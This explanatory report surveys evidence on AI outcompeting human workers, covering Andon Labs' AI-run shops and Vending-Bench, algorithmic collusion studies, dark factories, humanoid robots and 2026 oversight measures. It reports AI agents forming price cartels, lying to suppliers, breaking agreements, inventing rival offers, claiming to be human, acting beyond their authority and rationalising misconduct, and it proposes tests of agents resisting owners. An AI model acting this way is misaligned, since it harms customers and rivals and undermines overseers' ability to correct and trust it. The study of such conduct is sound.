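Leontief thought the history of earlier machines was already no longer a guide. In 1982 he wrote that machines were now taking over "the functions of the human nervous system" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). US unemployment passed 10% that year, which seemed to support his view, but it has generally stayed far below that level since. Computers replaced many clerks and operators but left plenty of work that only people could do.

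As people grow richer, they spend more of their money on services, and this shift had created jobs for workers leaving farms and factories. Leontief also argued that the shift must slow once services make up 70% or 90% of output, and that automation within services would then outweigh it. He was right that the shift must slow, but that doesn't limit the number of jobs. Even if services made up 100% of output, people could keep inventing new ones, and whether that created jobs would depend on whether people or machines could provide them more cheaply.

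Earlier machines raised wages because each left some necessary work to people. This pattern would end only if machines could learn new kinds of work about as quickly as displaced workers could, and could build, direct and repair one another. Both conditions follow from premises 1 and 2. If they hold, new industries would mainly add work done by machines. If people remain essential even for a few large and growing tasks, the old pattern could continue, perhaps with higher wages than ever.

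People also adapt more easily when change is slow. Tractors became almost completely dominant about 60 years after they were first sold, so many farm families could adjust by sending their children into other trades. An industry that doubled every year or two, as in Binder's calculations, would leave little time for that.

These precedents do not show how likely AI is to outcompete humans. In 1900, a forecaster could have looked back on a century of canals, railways and steam engines, found that new machines had always created more work for horses, and predicted that the next one would too. The prediction would have failed because the next machine was more general, which nothing in the earlier figures could have revealed. For the same reason, two centuries of rising human wages do not guarantee that wages will keep rising. But horses are only one case, which is too few to show how often workers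 lose everything, and oil states have treated the people they did not need both well and badly. The precedents show that work can lose its value and that governments can neglect people they do not depend on. How likely either is with AI depends on what the machines can do and who controls them.

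## Experiments in which AI agents run businesses and markets

Experiments are a more direct test than history of whether AI agents can run a business. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, has done many of the best-known ones. It began with a simulated vending machine, then put a real one in Anthropic's offices, and in 2026 opened a shop and a café where an agent manages human staff. The agents at first gave their stock away and later ran a small vending business at a profit, but the shop was still losing money in September 2026.

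### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, according to Al-Sibai. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told the agent to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers through Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without telling the agent, acted as the wholesaler.

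Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When someone pointed this out, it agreed to stop, but it was offering discounts again within days. It also claimed for a while to be human and promised to deliver goods in person. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but expected better tools and instructions to fix many of the failures.

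Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that largely confirmed this. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had software to track customers, could always see what it had paid for an item, and could look up prices in a web browser. One of the most useful changes was making it check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. The business largely stopped having weeks with a loss and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had not trained the model to be a shopkeeper, so the improvement came from newer general models and ordinary office procedures.

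Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. On some nights the two agents sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that Cash was a poor supervisor because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Anyone who uses AI systems to audit other AI systems would face the same problem.

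People could still talk the agents into bad deals. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, below the legal minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. When Anthropic lent the system to the Wall Street Journal, reporters persuaded it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). People also delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and Claudius had to check with a person before it bought anything.

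Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of only a little over $14,000. The agents could pay Andon Labs to do physical work such as restocking. In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better than the office vending agent. He may be right, but testing this would require giving a human manager an identical machine with the same customers.

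### A shop and a café with human staff

Andon Market opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to manage. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, chose the merchandise, set the prices and opening hours, and held about 20 job interviews by video call with its camera off.

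In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People played a large part in the dismissal. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written an attendance policy, lost track of it, and spent months issuing warnings and arranging training. Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and the lab's staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs is also the legal employer and guarantees the workers' pay.

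Reports disagree about which model made the decision. Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6, while a post by Andon Labs, embedded in Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!* (2026), names Claude Opus 4.8. The lab, which had replayed the case on seven leading models, adds that most models would have done the same. Luna was no stricter after the dismissal, when it ran on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. In July, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late and Luna logged "no issue", according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Petersson thinks a human boss would have dismissed the first worker much sooner.

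Petersson also told Fortune that agents now run real businesses without any human decision-makers, but the dismissal doesn't fit that description. News Anyway reports that an automated monitor compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab, whose staff can step in.

By mid-September the $100,000 was down to $60,000. Five months' rent is $37,500, so a human manager might also have struggled if the rent comes out of that budget. A reporter for the news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, found no other customers in the shop and wrote that its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. One of the clerks told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back, because that would leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also keeps asking him to pick up a coaster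 that is really an electrical cover built into the floor. Still, he called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 with a $21,000 budget. Its AI agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity, internet, wholesaler accounts and an outdoor seating permit, and advertised for staff. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blames the model's limited context window (the amount of text it can process at once), saying that Mona lost track of old orders when they dropped out of the window.

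By May, the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* puts spending under Gemini at about $38,000 against revenue of $9,000. The budget and revenue total only $30,000, so Andon Labs presumably paid the rest. The lab later moved Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cut back the orders.

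Both businesses resemble the arrangement Cotra and Lee discussed, in which AI makes the high-level decisions and people carry them out. In practice the workers also correct the AI's decisions, which makes them difficult to replace even when the manager is a machine. When Mona missed the bakery's deadline, the baristas bought pastries at a supermarket, and one of them told reporters that Mona would have had a very hard time without somebody to fix things.

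In September 2026, Andon Labs released Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to its agents. The platform could produce evidence from many more industries, but it also gives the lab a commercial interest in showing that agents can manage companies.

### Vending-Bench

A simulation can test agents over a longer period, without people to stock the shelves. In Vending-Bench 2, the current version of Andon Labs' simulated business, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of which try to exploit it. A model's score is its average result over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

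Scores on Vending-Bench have risen quickly. Every model failed the original test at first, and the best one, Claude Sonnet 3.5, emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime in progress. *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French report on the lab's work, says that Claude Opus 4 passed the human baseline in May 2025 and that scores have kept improving with new models. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 finished Vending-Bench 2 in early 2026 with an average of just over $8,000, against just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182 in July, about 40% more than Opus 4.6.

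These results are good evidence that models can now pursue a goal through a very long series of decisions, which early models could not do. They are weaker evidence of how well models would run real shops. Demand in the simulation follows rules that the designers wrote, whereas Luna had to work out what people in one San Francisco neighbourhood wanted to buy, and apparently got it wrong. The simulation also leaves out practical problems such as the electrical cover on the floor and the clerk who ignores instructions.

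### Paid projects from start to finish

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents can deliver finished work that a client would pay for. They gave agents 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. The median project had taken a person about 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators compared the agent's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

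The best agent in October 2025, Manus, produced acceptable work for six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Much stronger models have appeared since, so the figure is useful mainly as a baseline for measuring progress.

The index does not measure the loss of paid work. An agent that did 90% of every project and left the rest to a person would score zero, although it might reduce the freelancer's hours by 90%. An agent could also score 100% and still be unable to do physical work, which the index does not cover, so assessing premise 1 also requires evidence about robots.

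### Pricing and collusion

The experiments above mostly put one agent, or one team of agents, in charge of a business. Premise 3 is about what happens when several businesses compete, and economists had begun to study competing pricing programs before language models could run a shop. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. The researchers measured collusion with the formula

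Δ = (*π* − *π*ᶜ) / (*π*ᵐ − *π*ᶜ)

where *π* is the profit a program actually makes, *π*ᶜ the profit under normal competition, and *π*ᵐ the profit if all the sellers acted as one monopoly. If competition would give each seller $50 a week and monopoly $100, a seller that makes $90 has a Δ of 0.8. The programs typically ended up between 0.7 and 0.9. They had learned to answer a price cut with cuts of their own and then gradually return to high prices.

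Punishment of this kind can keep prices high without any agreement. Suppose two sellers each make $100 a week while both charge the monopoly price, and one can make $150 a week by undercutting the other. If the rival notices after a week and starts a five-week price war, the seller who undercut makes $50 extra in the first week, then $50 less than before in each of the next five. Undercutting is profitable only if the rival is slow to notice or soon ends the price war.

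The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, too many for any real shop. Language models learn much faster because they have already been trained on text about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told agents based on GPT-4 to maximise long-run profit, and within a few hundred rounds the agents were charging more than competitive prices. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went. The agents' written plans often mentioned avoiding price wars.

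In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench, each agent runs its own vending machine at the same location and can write to the others. Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel to fix prices, and later Claude models also formed cartels. Opus 5 cancelled an agreement with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and didn't tell it for a week, during which both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being asked and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

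The cartels are some evidence against the competition argument, which assumes that rivals cannot agree to hold back. Agents that can agree on a price might also be able to agree on limits to what they do to people. But the cartels helped the agents follow their instructions to make money, and limits that protected people would usually cost them money. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke its agreements 11 times, so somebody would probably need to enforce such limits.

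In an Anthropic experiment reported in April 2026, Claude agents used real money to buy and sell goods for 69 employees, with no human intervention. They made 186 deals worth about $4,000 in total, or roughly $21 each. Anthropic ran four versions of the market side by side, and *Andon Labs lance Pion* describes a stark gap in performance that the participants could not detect. Owners who don't know they got a bad price have no reason to change agents, which weakens the argument that owners can judge an agent by its results. The problem would be smaller for owners who could compare many similar deals.

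### Do agents that behave worse earn more?

Hendrycks's argument from natural selection depends on dishonest agents being more profitable, since otherwise companies would have no commercial reason to copy them. Andon Labs' tests are the most direct evidence so far on whether they are, because the lab tells every model to make as much money as possible and then examines how the model did it.

| Model | Conduct | Earnings |
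|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Organised a cartel, lied to suppliers, denied refunds | Ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds | Lost to GPT-5.5, which used clean tactics |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fewer cartels, no deception found | Less than earlier Claude models |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cartels in most runs | Disappointing |
| Claude Opus 5 | Broke 11 agreements, invented rival offers, ignored complaints | Record score alone, second in the Arena |

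The results show no clear pattern in whether misconduct pays. Those for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 support the idea that it does. But Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), relying on a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about Andon Labs' results, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 honestly. Distill Intelligence lists both cartels and weak performance for Fable 5, which is also evidence against the idea.

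Opus 5 scored its record $11,182 when it ran a business alone, although TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* presents the figure as the outcome of a competition. In the Arena, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made about $7,400 and broke two agreements, Opus 5 made about $7,000 and broke 11, and Kimi K3 made about $3,200 and broke one. Earnings therefore did not consistently rise with the number of broken agreements.

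Opus 4.8 provides the strongest evidence for a trade-off between honesty and profit. Anthropic had used Andon Labs' findings about earlier models to adjust the model's training, and *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that it behaved better and earned less. But it also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test of spatial reasoning where lying would not help, so weaker ability may explain at least some of the lower earnings.

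Comparing different models can't show whether dishonesty raises profits, because the models differ in ability as well as honesty. A better experiment would run many copies of one model in the same market, require a randomly chosen half to follow rules against lying and price-fixing, and compare the two groups' profits. Researchers could then add customers who remember bad treatment and courts that impose fines. If dishonesty raised yearly profit from $10,000 to $11,000, a 20% chance of a $5,000 fine would cancel the gain on average. Managers who fix prices in the United States can also go to prison. The agents in the existing simulation faced no comparable penalty, so it probably makes misconduct look more profitable than it would be in a well-policed market.

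Even this experiment would only compare honest agents with dishonest ones, while Premise 3 is about firms that delegate more and firms that delegate less. Testing it would also require otherwise identical businesses whose owners reviewed every decision, some decisions or none. Project Vend required human approval for purchases but had no matching shop that didn't require approval, so nobody knows how much this requirement hurt the business.

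The tests also show that a model's conduct can depend heavily on its instructions. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models five days before Andon Labs published its own results for the model. Both findings could be correct, since Anthropic ran standard audits and Andon Labs had the model compete for money over a year. Models may behave worse when they suspect that the customers aren't real. Petersson replies that nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a simulation from real operations, as people can tell a video game from real life. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds that models find ways to justify misconduct to themselves, which would make the misconduct harder for a supervisor to spot by reading their reasoning.

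### Testing self-sufficiency and loss of control

These experiments mainly test the part of premise 1 that concerns office work and management. They barely test premise 2, because people made the goods, drove the vans, stacked the shelves and generated the electricity. Even a shop with no staff would depend on thousands of workers at its suppliers.

Researchers could begin testing premise 2 with a workshop where robots make replacements for the parts that wear out in their own bodies and tools. They would keep people out for a year and record how far output fell, which is Cotra's test for adequacy. They would also need to count the human hours that went into everything the workshop bought. Premise 2 would become more plausible if those hours kept falling as the robots made more of the workshop's supplies. If the hours stopped falling at some component, such as computer chips or precision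 gearboxes, the machines would still depend on people for that component.

To test premise 4, the experiment would have to give an agent a reason to resist its owner. An owner could order a profitable agent to halve its prices, hand the business to a rival manager or close it, and researchers could record whether the agent obeyed, stalled or hid money. They would need to do this in a secure environment, with realistic opportunities to resist, and without telling the agent it was a test. Luna's willingness to accept correction is only weak evidence, because nothing in its behavior suggested it had much to gain by refusing.

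People might also lose control because they stop checking, even if the agent doesn't resist. Researchers could study this by planting errors in the accounts of many AI-run businesses and measuring how long the owners take to notice. The owners should have their own money at stake and face competitors, so that reviewing every decision has a downside for them. Andon Labs can watch its agents closely because that is the purpose of its shops. An owner who needed the shop to pay the rent might check less each month, like the managers in Hendrycks's example.

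## What factories, firms and regulators have done so far

A few factories now assemble phones, cars or robots with hardly anyone on the production line. People still install the machines, repair them and decide what to make. Humanoid robots do a little paid work, usually more slowly than a person. About a quarter of US businesses use AI. In 2026, regulators and AI companies took some autonomy back from AI systems, but only in narrow areas or for a few weeks.

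### Factories without lights

Engineers call a plant that needs nobody on site a dark factory, because machines can work without lights. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc opened its first fully automated line in 2001. By 2003, its plant near Mount Fuji could run unsupervised for up to a month while robots built about 50 new robots a day, according to VnExpress' *No lights, no workers*.

Fanuc uses robots to build robots, but this did not lead to the explosive growth of a self-expanding industry (premise 2). Fanuc sold its robots to customers instead of using them to build more plants, and workers at other companies had to supply the metal, chips and electricity. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped* points out that the robots also repeat the same few motions, so people have to reprogram them whenever the production process changes.

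Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing's Changping district is a newer example. It opened in July 2024, makes 10 million phones a year and is 81% automated by Xiaomi's count, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*. Xiaomi advertised one phone per second, but 10 million a year is one every 3.2 seconds if the plant runs nonstop. A few people still supervise and maintain the machines. *The last one turns off the lights*, an article from the German industrial trade fair Hannover Messe, suggests that most such plants are "lights-sparse", because people come in for maintenance, setup, audits and anything unusual.

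The plant's 81% automation rate doesn't measure how many phones it could make without people. Output might not change for the first few hours, but a line could stop completely if it jammed and nobody cleared it. Fanuc's plant could run for a month without people. Whether machines have reached what Cotra calls adequacy therefore depends on how long they have to run unattended. Self-sufficient AI would have to keep the factory, and every industry that supplies it, running indefinitely.

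Dark factories can already put pressure on competitors. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chang'an car plant in Chongqing where more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles produce a car every 60 seconds, at a cost 20% lower than with traditional methods. Suppose a rival spends $19,000 on each car and sells it for $20,000. The automated plant would spend $15,200, so it could charge $16,000 and still make a profit, while the rival would lose $3,000 on every car at that price. The rival would have to automate too, but it would not have to let a machine decide which cars to build. The saving therefore supports premise 1 directly and premise 3 only indirectly.

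Some companies are also automating supervision. Samsung plans to make its factories fully or almost fully automatic by 2030, with AI agents taking over the foreman's job of watching the machines and adjusting the process, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026). At a Hyundai plant in Singapore that opened in 2023, robots do about half of all tasks. Robot dogs there followed human workers and recorded their work, and AI flagged any result that did not meet the standard people had set.

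A World Economic Forum report predicts that factory workers will move into jobs where they decide what a system should optimise and settle the cases with serious consequences. An economist discussing the report in Business Standard adds that these jobs need fewer people than the old ones did. The workers could bargain for good pay if they are hard to replace, but if they mostly approve what the system recommends, they may keep their jobs and have little control.

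### What humanoid robots do at work

More than five million industrial robots work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026), and almost none of them look human. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* reports a finding by the research firm Counterpoint that more than three-fifths of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainers, researchers or companies gathering training data. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) includes an estimate by the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but that only a few thousand are working.

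One of the best-documented trials took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. For 11 months, two Figure 02 humanoids placed sheet-metal parts in a fixture, where a conventional robotic arm welded them, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). The humanoids ran for about 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. Their forearms failed more often than any other part.

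Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists targets of 84 seconds to load three parts, over 99% accuracy and no human interventions during a shift, but does not give the results. The totals of 90,000 parts and 1,250 hours work out to an average of about 150 seconds per three-part load. Some of that time was probably spent waiting for the line, so the robots may have met the 84-second target whenever there was work to do.

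BMW Group (2026) announced that in June 2026 the next model, Figure 03, began sorting parts into trolleys for people to install. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that BMW's head of logistics at the plant said the robots were "still slower than humans" but improving quickly.

Chinese factories are running similar trials. The table combines figures from City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) and Jacobs's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. Most of the figures originally came from the companies that make or use the robots.

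| Robot | Task | Speed | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuavo | Loading bearing parts | 35–40 seconds; a skilled worker takes 15 | Over 98% |
| Aitu | Separating and positioning fabric | 20–30% of a worker's output | 97% at separating one type of fabric |
| UBTech Walker S2 | Moving parts, stacking boxes | 30–50% of a worker's output | Not given |
| G2 | Tapping holes in seat-belt parts | As little as 12.9 seconds; a worker took 18 | Not given for this task |

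A robot with a 98% success rate needs somebody nearby to fix its failures. The Kuavo robot makes nearly 100 attempts an hour, so at that rate it could fail almost twice an hour. If failures are independent, a robot with a success rate of *p* has a probability of *p*ⁿ of succeeding in all *n* attempts. To have an even chance of finishing an eight-hour shift without a failure, the Kuavo robot would need a success rate of about 99.9%. For the same chance over a month without people, as at Fanuc's plant, it would need about 99.999%.

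The G2 came closer in another trial, completing 2,283 tasks over eight hours without an error. If its true failure rate were above about 0.13% per task, it would have had less than a 5% chance of completing them all without an error. But a single shift doesn't show how the robot copes with months of dust and wear. When a reporter for 潮新闻 returned to one of the carmaker Zeekr's factories to see its humanoids, the robots had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment. Other manufacturers turned down requests to visit, most often giving the same reason.

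The company accounts also suggest that paid work for humanoid robots is scarce. Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, moved more than 100,000 containers at one warehouse of the logistics company GXO (Agility Robotics, *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment*). Toyota's Canadian factories agreed to rent the robot after a trial (Agility Robotics, 2026). By September 2026, Digit robots had worked over 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, but Agility's sales in 2025 were only $1.8 million, against an operating loss of $140 million (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Agility's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362 (Nexithon Technologies). At the $8,500 a month that Agility plans to charge for its next model, that would cover six months' rent for three or four robots.

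The hourly cost of renting a robot depends on how long and how fast it works. At $8,500 a month, a robot would cost about $12 an hour if it never stopped and about $49 if it worked 40 hours a week. If it worked at 40% of a person's speed, which is within the range UBTech gives for its own robot, replacing an hour of human work would cost about $29 in the first case and $123 in the second. At that speed, it could compete with an American factory worker only if it ran almost around the clock. Doubling its speed would halve both costs.

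### Why simpler machines often win

A machine built for one job doesn't need legs, a sense of balance or a hand that can grip any object. A fixed robotic arm can load a part in as little as 10 seconds, while the Kuavo humanoid takes 35 to 40. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, calls humanoids "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". He also says car factories are already so automated that automating the remaining tasks may not save much, according to Vanguardia's *Robots humanoides*, a Spanish version of a New York Times report. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs.

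Humanoids are more useful where the work keeps changing. Much of the cost of a conventional robot goes into installing it and ensuring that every part arrives in the same position. A small manufacturer that often switches products may never recover that cost, while a humanoid can stand where a worker stood and use the same equipment. This advantage is still incomplete, because the Walker S2 needs a person to change its hands between tasks.

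Policy Gradients compares humanoids with the first electric motors in factories. Owners first put a motor where the steam engine had been and gained little. Productivity rose only after engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole floor. AI might likewise have its largest effect by making ordinary industrial robots easier to set up, which is close to what Drexler expects. Poor results from humanoids are therefore weak evidence against premise 1.

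Humanoid robots are also getting cheaper quickly. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree fell 72%, from about $82,600 in 2023 to about $23,000 in 2025. Cheap robots will not replace many workers until they are reliable, but by then price may no longer slow their spread.

### AI as a tool and AI that decides

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, with the share rising to over 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau survey figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consultancy McKinsey found that 37% of the companies it surveyed reported any effect from AI on operating profit, the same share as before. In a 2025 Deloitte survey of 600 executives at large manufacturers, 29% said they used AI or machine learning across a plant or network (Holmes, *AI manufacturing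 must start with workers*, 2026).

If delegating to AI already gave firms a large advantage, more of them would probably notice it in their profits. But the gains can go to customers instead. Suppose every law firm uses AI to draft contracts in half the time, and competition makes them all halve their fees. The firms' profits hardly change, yet a firm that refused to use AI would lose its clients. Flat profits are therefore compatible with premise 3, but they don't support the idea that firms using AI are already pulling ahead of the rest.

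These surveys also count very different things as AI use, from a manager asking a chatbot to improve an email to a company letting software order stock without anyone's approval. AI is a tool if nothing happens until a person responds, but this company has delegated a decision because the order goes out anyway.

The Indian pharmaceutical company ACG uses AI as a tool, and its operators still make the decisions. It makes more than 5,000 products, partly on equipment over 60 years old, and operators used to set up the machines from experience. Now a model trained on two years of records recommends the settings, while operators enter them and help correct the model, according to Business Standard. If the recommendations were right for two years, the operators might stop considering them and simply type them in. ACG would then have delegated the decisions to the model without announcing it, and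 a survey would still count it as a company where people make them.

Driverless taxis clearly involve delegation, because nobody in the car can correct a mistake, but the decisions are narrow. Andon Labs delegates a wider range of decisions to the agents that run its shops, though on a tiny scale and with staff watching. None of the surveys measures how much authority firms have handed over, which is the subject of premise 3.

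### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that people are already losing jobs to AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a paper by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They analysed payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how many tasks AI could help with or perform, then followed employment by age from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

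By July 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 6%, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had grown by 6–9%. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, it had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak. The study also compared young workers within the same firms, so that a bad year for one company would not distort the result. Employment in the most exposed jobs had still fallen by about 13% relative to the least exposed. For example, if a firm's young workforce in the least exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, its young workforce in the most exposed jobs would have shrunk from 100 to about 96.

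The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to learn or to improve their own work. This pattern makes AI a more plausible cause than a general slump in hiring. Pay hardly changed, so employers seem to have hired fewer beginners rather than paid them less. The economic models predict lower wages, but the damage may first appear as fewer job openings.

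The study is observational, and its results could partly reflect technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic and the higher interest rates that followed. The researchers found similar results when they left out technology firms, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule out others. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. It found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The two studies can both be right, because an average over all workers can hide losses among beginners, and Danish employers may have reacted differently from American ones.

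The age pattern fits Drago and Laine's prediction that firms will stop hiring juniors first. It also fits the more ordinary explanation that young people are moving into other occupations, as earlier generations did. Both studies use data from before the much stronger models of 2026, so they are better evidence of how displacement begins than of how far it has gone.

### Firms that changed course and workers who resisted

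Companies sometimes take work back from AI for purely commercial reasons. Vanguardia reports that Ford used AI to improve the quality of its cars and reduce recalls, but the system made mistakes, and the company hired 350 experienced engineers, some of them out of retirement. Ford didn't need an agreement with its rivals to do this, because having experts check the work was the better business decision. Its experience doesn't show what happens when human checking makes a firm less profitable, which is the harder case for premise 3.

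Ford's case does show that delegation was still reversible in 2026, because the engineers who knew how to find the faults were alive and willing to return. If Ford had relied on AI for 20 years and trained no successors, it would have had no such engineers to bring back. Kulveit and colleagues expect early steps to become permanent in this way.

Hyundai's employees in South Korea went on strike in July 2026 to demand a say in how the company uses robots. Striking gives them leverage only while Hyundai needs them to build cars. Carscoops reports that General Motors has begun grading its suppliers on how many workers they replace with robots. A supplier may automate to keep its largest customer even if its own managers would rather wait.

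Governments have mostly tried to get ahead in robotics rather than slow it down. In July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission banned imports of Chinese humanoids and other advanced robots, which puts China at a disadvantage but does not limit automation by American firms. China started a programme that aims to move around 10,000 robots from testing into real workplaces by the end of 2026.

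Existing safety rules are mainly meant to prevent injuries. Under American guidelines, factories should fence off industrial robots, slow them down near people and cut their power during maintenance. A dark factory could satisfy many such rules by keeping people out. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a review of policy in the United States, the European Union and Britain, concludes that rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not fit highly autonomous machines that keep learning. It recommends compulsory testing, certification and clearer liability. These measures would help to protect people around robots, but would not by themselves ensure human control of an economy run by robots.

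### Waymo, OpenAI and Anthropic

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, from running driverless cars on freeways. Several of its cars had entered a closed construction zone, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

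The Waymo ban is good evidence that a government can still withdraw autonomy from a machine. But it was easy in this case because Waymo needs permission to operate, its cars made their mistakes in public, and the company kept most of its business. A regulator would find it much harder to notice that a factory's managers no longer understood their software.

Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If that is right, replacing driverless cars with human drivers would injure more people, so regulators who care about safety have a strong reason to let the cars return to the road. Limits on AI are hardest to defend where it does the job better than people, and those who argue that humans would be outcompeted assume it will do so across the whole economy.

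OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said it now trains such models without a live internet connection and has a control, known as Control Room, that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Alexander (2026) notes in *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* that OpenAI's general models have begun to control robots directly, so this control matters beyond chatbots.

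The 11-day pause shows that a leading company can stop briefly, at least after a scare. Stopping also caused relatively little disruption because the models were still in training and no hospital or power station depended on them. If the same models ran the electricity grid, a switch that shut them down within 35 seconds could cause a blackout, so operators might hesitate to use it.

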